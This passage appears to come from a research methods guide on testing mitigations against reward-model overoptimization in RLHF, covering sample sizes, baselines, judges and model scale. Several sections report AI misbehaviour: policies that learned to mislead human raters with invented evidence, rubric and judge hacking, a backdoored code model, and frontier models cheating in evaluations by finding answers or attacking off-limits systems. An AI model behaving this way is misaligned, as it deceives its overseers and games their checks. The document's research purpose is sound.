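With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures on the same nine policies, so the best measure probably did well partly by luck. Higher accuracy did not always produce a better policy. InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model chose correct answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for the 7-billion-parameter version, but the smaller one trained the better policy, by a margin that implies people would prefer that policy's answers about 54% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the model they started from, although the differences were within the margin of error.

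Accuracy is therefore useful for discarding very poor reward models, but not for ranking the rest. A more informative check uses answers like those that optimization will produce. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, accuracy best predicted PPO results when each pair contained a highly ranked answer and a middling one. For best-of-n, the best pairs contained a middling answer and a poor one. Scoring five answers per prompt instead of two also improved the predictions slightly, from 0.64 to as much as 0.69 for PPO.

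### Training the reward model

The researcher should usually train her own reward model on the chosen comparisons, starting from the same base as the policy. She then knows whose choices the model was trained on, can repeat the training with different random seeds, and avoids the mismatch that ruined the Llama-based models. Malik and colleagues similarly advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model.

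A downloaded model can serve as an additional test, but its training data may be hard to separate into human and synthetic parts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a family of reward models, one of which scored highest in the RewardBench 2 comparison. Its developers used both people and AI to curate the data, which built on the earlier Skywork data and another mixture of eight datasets. Testing a mitigation on this model is realistic in that developers use such models, but any errors the mitigation corrects may have come from an AI labeller.

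### Changing one thing at a time

Moving directly from a planted flaw to a human-preference test changes the reward, the labels and the judge at once. If the mitigation then fails, the researcher won't know why. She can instead make the changes in five steps. The table shows, with invented numbers, how many percentage points better the penalty does than the control at each step.

| Step | Reward used for training | Judge | Gain from the penalty |
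|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw | Gold score plus a bonus for length | Gold model | +12 |
| Gold labels | Reward model trained on the gold model's choices | Gold model | +5 |
| Noisy labels | The same, with some choices reversed | Gold model | +9 |
| Human labels | Reward model trained on people's choices | Gold model | +4 |
| Human judging | The same policies as in the previous step | People | −1 |

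The fall in the gain from 12 to 5 suggests that length is only part of what goes wrong when a reward model learns from examples. The gain rises to 9 with noisy labels, perhaps because the noisier reward model relies more on length, so the penalty has more to correct. It falls to 4 with human labels, whose errors follow patterns that random reversals don't reproduce. The last step keeps the same policies and changes only the judge, so the gold model must penalize long answers more than people do.

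A researcher who had jumped from the first step to the last would know only that a gain of 12 had become a loss of 1. She might have blamed human inconsistency, although the noisy-label step shows that inconsistency made the penalty look more useful. Jumping only from gold labels to human labels would have hidden two large effects that cancel each other out. The gain changes only from 5 to 4, so the result would seem to carry over almost perfectly, even though the penalty might do much worse with cleaner human labels.

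The prompts, the pairs of answers and the number of comparisons should stay the same so that the results can be compared. The easiest way is to have the gold model relabel the pairs in the human dataset. In the noisy step, the researcher should reverse enough labels to match the measured disagreement among the raters. They should also train the gold model on other comparisons, since one trained on the same human labels would share the reward model's errors.

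She should use the same tuning procedure for both kinds of labels, meaning the same range of KL coefficients and the same rule for choosing among them, but the chosen coefficient can differ. Changing the labels can change the scale of the rewards, so the best coefficient may differ between simulated and human labels, as in AlpacaFarm. Keeping one value throughout could therefore mix the effect of the labels with that of a badly set penalty.

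The human-label step is also hard to interpret on its own. A lower gold score could mean that the mitigation failed, or that people's preferences differ from the gold model's scores. It would help to have people also judge the policies from the noisy-label step, which requires no extra training. The AlpacaFarm results showed that the effect of changing the judge can depend on which labels the policy was trained on.

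### Pushing the control arm until it fails

A test of a mitigation needs to run until quality in the control arm begins to fall. If training ends sooner, a useless mitigation will seem to have prevented a decline that wouldn't have happened anyway, and a useful one may seem worthless because there was no decline to prevent. If the control arm's best checkpoint is its last, that suggests training ended too soon.

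*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) includes a better comparison. In its mathematics experiments, the gold reward of policies trained with the baseline reward models fell by varying amounts as training continued, so the researchers could test whether the proposed reward model prevented this decline. For dialogue, they measured win rates against the starting policy throughout training, although the judge was another language model, Qwen3-Max.

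If quality keeps rising, the researcher can train for longer, weaken the KL penalty or use a smaller reward model. These changes should stay within what a developer might plausibly do, since enough optimization will break nearly any policy. If quality never falls within these limits, she can still measure the mitigation's drawbacks, but she has no evidence that it prevents overoptimization.

The control arm should also improve before it declines. With the Llama-based reward models, PPO hardly raised the policy above its starting score. A mitigation that happened to reduce the mismatch between reward model and policy would look very effective there, but it might do nothing for a developer whose reward model and policy already matched.

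### Tuning the baselines equally

Researchers naturally spend more time on their own method than on the alternatives, and this alone can produce an apparent gain. Suppose a mitigation has no effect and measured win rates vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points. If a researcher tries sixteen versions and reports the best, its score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. A baseline run only once does not have this bias. She can detect the error by rerunning the best version with a new seed and new prompts, because most of the gain will disappear.

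The baselines should include a KL penalty and early stopping, which take little effort and which most developers would try first. She should test KL penalty values both above and below the best one. If the best value is the largest or smallest she tried, the range was too narrow and the baseline is probably weaker than it could be.

For both the mitigation and the control, she chooses the best checkpoint on a set of prompts reserved for early stopping and measures its quality on another set. Otherwise, luck will inflate the chosen checkpoint's score, as it does for the best of sixteen versions. Comparing only the final checkpoints causes a larger error. If the control peaked at a 58% win rate against the starting policy and ended at 50%, a mitigation that ends at 57% seems to add seven points, but stopping the control at its peak would have done slightly better.

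Some mitigations also need human judgements for tuning, as the softer best-of-n rule did in the experiments by Khalaf and colleagues. The baseline should then get the same number of judgements, for example to choose a stopping point or improve the reward model. If only the mitigation gets them, its advantage may come from the extra labels.

### When slower training looks safer

A mitigation can seem to prevent reward hacking only because it slows training. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning can illustrate this, with the invented values α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 from the earlier example. Suppose KL divergence grows steadily in both arms, but a quarter as fast with the mitigation, and the mitigation changes nothing else.

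| Training steps | Control: KL (nats) | Control: gold score | Mitigation: KL (nats) | Mitigation: gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50 | 1.48 | 12.5 | 1.23 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.99 | 50 | 1.48 |
| 4,000 | 800 | −1.94 | 200 | 0.99 |

After 1,000 steps, the mitigated policy scores 1.48, about half a standard deviation above the control. But the control had the same score after 250 steps, and the mitigated policy falls to 0.99 if training continues. Lowering the learning rate might have had the same effect as the mitigation.

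This can happen when a mitigation makes rewards more alike. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how fast a policy improves when the reward model gives similar scores to the answers that the policy is likely to write. If V is the average variance of those scores under the starting policy, they proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

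V^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance by a factor of 64 therefore raises this minimum fourfold. The result holds for both the true reward and the proxy, however accurate the reward model is. Under simplifying assumptions, they also proved that improving a policy can take arbitrarily longer with a perfectly accurate reward model than with a very inaccurate one.

A penalty for disagreement among reward models, or a cap on high scores, could reduce the variance in this way. If a mitigation only halves every reward, it changes the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective just as doubling β would, so it acts as a stronger KL penalty. Rescaling the rewards to match the control's standard deviation removes this effect. Rescaling may not be enough if the mitigation shrinks the differences among common answers but leaves a few rare ones far apart.

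To check whether a mitigation only slows training, the researcher can plot quality against KL divergence and against the score from the unmodified reward model. If it does, its curve will match the control's in both plots. She needs both plots because KL divergence can grow for reasons unrelated to the reward. Using the modified reward in the second plot would be misleading because a penalty lowers an answer's score without changing the answer.

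Comparing policies after a fixed number of steps can also make a good mitigation look bad. Razin and colleagues found that a proxy could sometimes train a better policy than the true reward when the proxy's scores varied more. A mitigation that makes the reward more accurate but less varied might therefore trail the control early and overtake it later. Comparing the two along the whole curve would show whether this happens.

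### Repeating the test and fixing the settings

With only one run per arm, the researcher can't distinguish the mitigation's effect from luck, such as whether the policy discovers a rare phrase that the reward model scores too highly. The researcher should therefore train both the reward model and the policy with several seeds. Repeating only the policy training would understate the variation, because policies optimized against reward models of similar accuracy can turn out differently. If runs within an arm differ as much as the two arms do, the apparent benefit may be due to chance.

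Such checks are easy to skip. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about language-model benchmarks, in which only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

A researcher who tests a mitigation on one reward model could conclude that it works on human preferences when it only corrects a flaw in that model. Running several seeds doesn't rule this out, because they share the same training data and base model. Results that vary little between seeds but change sign between reward models would reveal the problem. The researcher should therefore train reward models on at least two human datasets and from two base models, with a matching policy for each base. She should also report each result separately, because a large gain on one reward model could offset a loss on another in an average.

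Finally, before anyone judges the final answers, she should settle the mitigation's settings, the checkpoints she will compare and the rule for excluding failed runs, and record the exact version of any language model that helps with the judging. Otherwise she could try several penalties, notice which one people liked and present it as the one she had planned. A penalty chosen this way usually works only in a narrow range of settings and does worse on new prompts. The company can guard against this by holding back one reward model and one set of prompts until the end.

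Human checks at the end of a mitigation study are often much smaller than the training experiment. Duan and colleagues trained policies with PPO on 20,000 prompts but had two experts compare only 50 pairs of answers. They concluded that their method had genuinely improved the responses, but with 50 pairs, even a 60% win rate would be hard to distinguish from chance.

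## Measuring whether people prefer the result

With a real reward model, there is no gold score to show whether a mitigation worked, so researchers have to collect judgements of the final answers from people or a substitute for them. They need enough judgements to tell an improvement from chance.

### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose that raters choose between the mitigated policy's answer and the control's. To distinguish a true win rate of 50% + δ from an even split, she needs about

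n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 0.25 / δ² = 1.96 / δ²

comparisons. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 0.25 is the variance of a single vote when the two policies are about equally good.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 196 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 53% | about 2,200 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

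With 2,500 comparisons, a true win rate of 52% would reach significance only about half the time.

Published tests sometimes use far smaller samples than these. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared two training methods on 32 prompts per dataset at each strength of KL penalty, with a language model as the judge. The new method won at every setting, but a win rate based on 32 prompts has a standard error of about nine percentage points. The judge compared each pair in both orders, which removes the effect of order but still leaves only 32 independent prompts.

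Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers a median of $21 an hour in 2023, and 805 comparisons cost them $242, or about 30 cents each. A test with two arms, three seeds and ten checkpoints needs sixty win rates. At 30 cents per comparison, the test would cost about $14,500 with 805 comparisons per win rate, or about $88,000 with 4,900. Pay has probably changed since 2023, so a current quote per comparison would give a better estimate.

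### Comparing two declines

With 805 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points. This is precise enough to show that a policy beats its starting model by ten points, but not to show that one policy declines less than another. Consider an invented result, with both arms judged against the same reference answers:

| Arm | Win rate at the peak | Final win rate | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
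| Control | 58% | 52% | 6 points |
| Mitigation | 57% | 53% | 4 points |

The measured decline was 2 points, or a third, smaller with the mitigation, but this difference is too uncertain to show whether the mitigation helped. It depends on four win rates, each with a standard error of 1.8 points. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 × √4, or 3.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 5 points against the mitigation to 9 points in its favour. Detecting a true difference of 2 points with 80% power would take about 19,600 comparisons for each of the four win rates.

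It is more efficient for raters to choose directly between each arm's peak and final answers than to compare each with a reference model's answers. This takes about 9,800 comparisons per arm, a quarter of the total.

Choosing the peak after seeing the data also exaggerates the fall. If a policy is equally good at ten checkpoints, the highest of its ten measured win rates will be about 2.8 points too high on average, so the policy will seem to have declined by that much. The error is smaller when one checkpoint is clearly the best. A mitigation that turns a sharp peak into a plateau could therefore show a larger false decline than the control. Measuring the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes this bias.

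More votes can't make up for too few training runs. If runs that differ only in their random seed vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each arm has three runs, the difference between the arms has a standard error of at least 2.4 points however many people vote. Halving that minimum takes twelve runs per arm.

### Substitutes for a gold score

Skilled raters cost more than crowdworkers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paid $1.50 to $3 for each three-minute judgement of an answer, and $1 to $9 for each ten-minute judgement of a program. At three minutes each, the 48,300 judgements in the sixty-win-rate design would take about 2,400 hours. Dubois and colleagues used language models as simulated raters, which cost $12 per 1,000 comparisons, compared with $300 for people.

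| Judge | Cost per judgement | Known errors | Does it share the proxy's flaws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | About 30 cents in 2023 | Favour longer answers; miss errors that take time to check | Yes, if similar raters labelled the proxy's training data |
| Experts | A few dollars for a few minutes' work | Still miss persuasive errors when short of time; may want different things from ordinary users | Less often, if they have time to check |
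| Held-out reward model | Almost nothing after training | Unreliable on answers unlike its training data | Often, especially with the same raters, data or base model |
| Language-model judge | About 1 cent in 2023 | Rewards claims of quality; verdict depends on its instructions | Often, even across model families |
| Task with checkable answers | Almost nothing once the answers exist | Measures correctness and little else | No, unless the same checks were part of the reward |

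Crowdworkers' preference for longer answers can distort a test of a length penalty. In AlpacaFarm, human raters gave the PPO model a higher win rate than ChatGPT, 55.1% against 52.9%. Dubois and colleagues think ChatGPT probably scored lower because they had told it to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and the raters preferred longer ones. A policy trained with a length penalty would have the same disadvantage with these raters, even if its shorter answers served users better.

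A held-out reward model needs human comparisons of its own. The 10,000 comparisons that Dubois and colleagues collected for training cost about $3,000, much less than having people judge sixty checkpoints. But a second model trained on the same people's choices will probably repeat some of the proxy's mistakes, as the larger T5 model apparently did in the ensemble experiments. New raters and a different base model reduce this risk but don't remove biases that most raters have.

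### When raters approve wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on a reward learned from people makes a policy better at its task or only better at convincing people. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could check the raters' judgments as well as the policies' answers.

In the first task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters could consult the passage, about 5,000 tokens long on average, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the policy wrote a program. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could run it on their own tests.

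The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO. For the questions, they used two reward models in separate runs, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest available tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple ones. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

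| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more of the answers after training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The last column covers only problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so its figures don't come from the trained policy failing on different problems. Carelessness doesn't explain them either, because raters used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs.

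The trained policies argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Their programs were harder to read, so raters depended more on their own tests. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easier to find.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment.

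Researchers dispute how natural the experiment was. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs may account for much of the result. They found that the training code cut each passage to 482 tokens, which usually removed the information the policy needed. The reward models never received the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

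When Chandna and colleagues repeated the question task with the Arena reward, full passages, a newer policy model and step-by-step reasoning, reward and accuracy rose together. When they went back to shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but still didn't fall during training as it had in the original setup, so the shortened text can't be the whole explanation. They reran only this setting and didn't repeat the human study. The original researchers replied that they had withheld the passage to imitate raters who have no time to read it, and that many companies also shorten texts to save computing.

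The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF usually produces misleading policies, but the results from people judging these particular policies still stand. Experienced raters who had the passage approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers, so a mitigation that produced such a policy could win a human evaluation.

### How approval rises while quality falls

Suppose that a fraction a of a policy's answers are correct, and that raters approve a fraction t of the correct answers and f of the wrong ones. Then

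approval = a · t + (1 − a) · f.

Training can raise approval by raising accuracy (a), which is what the developer wants, or by raising the share of wrong answers that raters approve (f). Suppose half of the answers are correct, and raters approve 70% of the correct answers and 41% of the wrong ones. Approval is then 55.5%. If training lowers accuracy to 45% but raises f to 65%, about as much as in the question task, approval rises to 67%. A researcher who saw only the votes would report a gain of almost 12 points.

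Researchers can separate the two causes on checkable tasks because they can measure a. They can mix questions with known answers into the test, hide the answers from the raters, and calculate f at every checkpoint. With 250 questions and half of the answers wrong, f has a standard error of about 4.5 points, which is small enough to detect a rise of 24 points but not one of five.

These questions can't show whether people find a policy too wordy or flattering, and a policy may be accurate in arithmetic while giving persuasive but bad advice. They also stop being a reliable check if they influence training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that a policy's accuracy collapsed late in training while a model evaluator's reward kept rising, and that supplying known answers for 1% or 10% of the prompts prevented the collapse. A developer who does this needs a separate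 set of questions for the final test.

### Model judges and optimized answers

Language-model judges can make the same mistake as hurried raters. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems, using each model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The model judged its answers without an answer key. In the main experiment, it accepted 72% of them before training and 94% afterwards, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

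Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. A panel that required a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model to all accept an answer still passed 55% of the wrong answers in one run, and an average of 65% over three runs. Adding a second or third judge is therefore a weak safeguard, even if it comes from a different developer and wasn't used in training.

Zhou kept accuracy low by preventing the policy from reasoning before it answered. Since approval can't exceed 100%, the gap between approval and accuracy can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, so the danger is greatest on tasks that the policy usually fails. When the policies could reason and got 76% to 88% of the problems right, the gap was only 9 to 13 points.

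Making the judge write down its own answer first reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%. This works well for arithmetic, where the judge can compare two numbers, but a request for advice on a difficult conversation has no single correct answer to compare against.

The same weakness can affect gold-model experiments. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a 120-billion-parameter model as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. When policies were trained with judges that answered immediately, the gold score fell as the proxy score rose, which is the usual pattern. With judges that reasoned first, the gold score kept rising, which looked like a solution to overoptimization.

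When the researchers read the output of one of these policies, they found that it wasn't answering the requests. It had learned a kind of response that the gold judge rated highly anyway, and all of the more than 100 examples they inspected were of this kind. GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training, preferred this policy's creative writing to a much stronger model's about 90% of the time. Anyone reading a few responses would have seen the problem, but neither the gold score nor a separate benchmark showed it.

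Verdicts also depend on what the judge is told to look for. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to satisfy rubrics, which are lists of things a good answer should contain. Three leading models then compared a medical policy with the model it started from. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't.

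Judges without the rubric rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding something. Each judge had matched human graders on single criteria about as well as human graders match one another, so that check did not reveal the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues did not ask people which whole answers were better, so the judges without the rubric may have undervalued thoroughness.

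Changing the judge's instructions can also expose inflated scores. *OPD Before RL* (2026) regraded responses from a policy trained on rubrics, telling the judge not to credit a response merely for claiming to be correct. The average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

### Agreement between model judges and people

A few recent papers compared model judges with people on the outputs of trained policies. The results were better than these failures might lead us to expect, but the comparisons were small and most of the policies had not obviously collapsed.

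*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) used 200 comparisons from all stages of a PPO run that applied the paper's own mitigation. Two of the researchers agreed with each other on 78% of the comparisons and with GPT-5-nano on about 75%. The researchers gave the policy win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, and GPT-5-nano gave it 68.5%. Because these results pool all the checkpoints, they don't show whether agreement was worse at the end of training, when hacking is most likely.

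In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority of four model judges preferred the trained policy in 63.3% of comparisons and its starting model in 13.3%. People preferred the trained policy in 50.7% and the starting model in 8.7%, with many more ties. Both groups favoured the trained policy, but the size of its advantage depends on how ties are counted. Counting a tie as half a win gives the trained policy 75% with model judges and 71% with people, while ignoring ties gives it 83% and 85%. Researchers should therefore decide how to count ties before seeing the votes.

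*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared a judge of harmful behaviour with three of the researchers, who rated the same 150 responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning. The judge's rankings agreed with the human ratings about as well as a third person's did, but it rated some kinds of response as less harmful than people did. The paper therefore relies on the judge more to track changes during training than to measure the absolute amount of harm.

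An agreement rate alone can't show whether a judge is safe to use. Suppose a judge and a person disagree on a quarter of pairs. If the judge favours the policy in half of these and the reference in the other half, the policy's win rate under the judge matches the human one exactly. If the judge favours the policy in four-fifths of them, the win rate is 15 points too high, though agreement is 75% in both cases. A judge could move from the first case to the second as training proceeds, and the mitigated and control arms could reach that point at different times.

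### Combining a cheap judge with human votes

The researcher can correct for this by having people vote on a random sample of the pairs that the model judges. She measures how far the judge's verdicts differ from the human votes in the sample, and adjusts the judge's overall win rate accordingly. With the best adjustment, the number of human votes she needs falls by a factor of

1 − ρ²,

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human votes, provided that the model has judged many more pairs than people have.

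A model judge saves fewer human votes than its low price suggests. If wins and losses are about equally common and the judge agrees with people 75% of the time, ρ is 0.5, and detecting a 52% win rate takes about 3,700 human votes instead of 4,900. At 90% agreement, ρ is 0.8 and it takes about 1,800. The sample of human votes must cover each arm and checkpoint being compared, because a correction measured early in training may be wrong for the answers the policy writes later.

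## Testing across model size and optimization pressure

A win rate from human votes, however precise, describes only the policies that people judged. A developer who tests a length penalty on a 1-billion-parameter policy but plans to use it on a 70-billion-parameter one also needs to know how the effect changes with size. A test at one size can't show this, because a penalty that adds five points to the win rate at 1 billion parameters may help more, help less or do harm in larger policies. Testing a second size suggests a direction, but not whether the trend continues, levels off or reverses.

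### Four quantities that change together

Scaling up can mean a larger policy, a larger reward model, more preference data or more optimization pressure. In the gold-model experiments, larger reward models and more preference data reduced overoptimization, while more optimization pressure eventually caused it. A researcher who increases two of these at once may see no effect because they cancel out, or may attribute the effect of one to the other.

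Experimenters can easily change several variables at once by accident. Gao and colleagues point out that an earlier Anthropic study enlarged the policy and the reward model together. Aouad and colleagues increased their data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement they attribute to the number of comparisons may come from the variety of prompts.

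Training two policies for the same amount of time can also put them under different amounts of pressure. After the same number of reinforcement-learning steps, Gao and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter policy had a lower KL divergence than their 1.2-billion-parameter one, so comparing them at a fixed step would have tested the larger policy under less pressure.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through size or through data. But later experiments showed that reward models with similar accuracy can produce very different policies, so it is safer to vary size and data separately than to use loss in place of both.

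### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues optimized their two policies against the same 12-million-parameter reward model, then repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though the researchers had thought a larger policy might exploit the reward model sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly identical for the two policies. The researchers list testing only two policy sizes as a limitation, since other sizes might reveal a trend.

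In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a clear effect of model size. They used direct preference optimization and two related methods to train policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 judged how often each policy's summaries beat the reference ones. Under the same settings, the smallest policy moved much further from its starting point, and its win rate began to fall almost at once. The largest policy's win rate fell less, and hardly at all with one of the three methods.

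The two results are compatible. Direct methods have no separate reward model, so the same network learns the preferences and generates the answers. Enlarging the policy therefore also enlarges the model that learns the preferences, and enlarging that model reduced overoptimization in the earlier experiments too. The experiments by Rafailov and colleagues therefore can't isolate the effect of enlarging only the policy.

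They also measured how much of the reward implied by each trained policy answer length could predict. Length explained far more in the 1-billion-parameter policy than in the larger ones, and more at every size when the policy had to stay close to its starting point. A length penalty might therefore have more to correct in a small model than in a large one. Adding a length correction at 2.8 billion parameters did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse, so the policy was probably exploiting other features as well.

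Raychev and colleagues varied only the policy's size and kept the reward judge at 4 billion parameters. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters reached their highest gold ratings near the end of training, around step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. A developer who chose a stopping point based on the 1.7-billion-parameter run would have trained the largest policy for more than 300 steps past its peak.

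With a judge that answered immediately, the 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving until about step 450, so the effect of policy size depended on the reward. The early peak doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared peaks by KL divergence, because a larger policy might cover the same distance in fewer steps. The newer experiment's uncertainty estimates leave out variation between training runs, and its ratings come from a gold model.

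### Planted flaws at larger sizes

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of four sizes to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. Their flawed reward scored the form of the response and strongly favoured refusing. A much larger model then judged which responses were hacks.

| Policy size | Responses judged to be hacks |
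|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% |

The decline shows no sign of stopping across the first three model sizes. A straight line fitted to those sizes, with each doubling counted as one step, predicts an impossible rate of −3.6% at 32 billion parameters. A curve that falls by the same proportion with each doubling predicts 9%, half the observed rate. Even at the largest size, the judge rated the trained model's response worse than the starting model's in 54.9% of cases.

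The ranking of training methods also changed with model size. In a harsher test, Yao and colleagues rewarded one exact refusal phrase and penalized everything else. At 2 billion parameters, training with the DAPO algorithm led to hacks in 67.2% of responses, compared with 48% to 53% for GRPO at every size tested. At 8 billion, DAPO had the lowest rate of the three algorithms, 45.5%.

In the grid puzzles that Çağatan and Zhao adapted, the gap between visible and hidden reward persisted in larger models, but there is little evidence at 14 billion parameters. At that size, they ran three seeds only on two puzzles where the visible reward matches the intended goal, and their budget limited runs on the two puzzles where the rewards differ.

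### Hacking rates of frontier models

Other tests cover commercial models, which are much larger. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The tested models had to find a hidden string in a simulated computer system without breaking the rules of the task. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system that was off limits.

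AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that a developer's training techniques matter a great deal. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the rates from AISI's chart, which ranged from 7.8% to 14.1% across five models. The highest rate, 67 of 475 runs, has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so some differences between models with similar rates could be due to chance. AISI treats all the rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

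Two other tests found much wider differences. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results that Gray Swan, an AI security company, published in December 2026. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* describes CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

| Test | Lowest reported rate | Highest reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cybersecurity tasks | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |
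| Gray Swan, 25 scenarios | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| CheatBench, agent tasks | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 78% (Grok) |

Cheating rates depend on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% in Gray Swan's and 11% in CheatBench. Rates also vary by developer. IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places in Gray Swan's ranking. Nobody can tell from these figures how cheating changes with model size, because most of the developers don't publish parameter counts and the models differ in many other ways.

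These tests mostly concern coding and agent tasks, in which a model can find an answer key or tamper with a grader. They don't measure whether a policy pads its answers or flatters users to get a higher score from a reward model trained on human preferences. A developer could eliminate cheating on coding and agent tasks and still have a policy that pads and flatters.

### Repeated rounds of feedback

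Developers often collect new comparisons as the policy changes, retrain the reward model on them and continue training. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to predict how much this helps. Suppose that training covers a total distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, in k rounds of equal length. If α and β are the same in every round and the distances add up, each round gains

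(d/k)(α − β log(d/k)).

Since log(d/k) equals log d − log k, the k rounds together gain

d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The last term is the benefit of dividing the training into rounds. It contains β but not α, so fresh feedback should reduce the losses from extrapolation but not those from ordinary noise. With the earlier invented values, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, one round reaches a gold score of 1.48 at about 55 nats. At the same distance, the score is 2.50 with two rounds, 3.10 with three and 3.53 with four, so each additional round helps less.

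The formula can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. It implies that k rounds, each run to its own peak, would gain k times as much as one, and that splitting a fixed distance into more and more rounds would raise the score indefinitely. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a gold model in place of human raters. In each round, the gold model compared answers that the latest policy gave to 1,000 instructions. Overoptimization decreased from round to round but did not disappear, and for most versions of the procedure the gains diminished after three rounds. The log k term predicts diminishing gains, but the researchers' main analysis doesn't fit that term to the results, and many other curves also flatten.

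The details fit the derivation less well. The derivation assumes that distances add up, which is most nearly true of a version in which each round continued from the previous round's policy. This version did worst, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds. The most reliable version restarted from the original policy each round and trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. Restarting means the distances don't add up, and the growing dataset should change α and β.

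The rounds were also long. In the first, the gold score turned negative beyond about 200 nats, so a policy that continued from there started the next round with a negative score. A closer test of the formula would stop each round before the gold score peaks. The experiment does show that fresh comparisons help by themselves, because training on only the latest ones beat a single round. Adding the older comparisons helped further.

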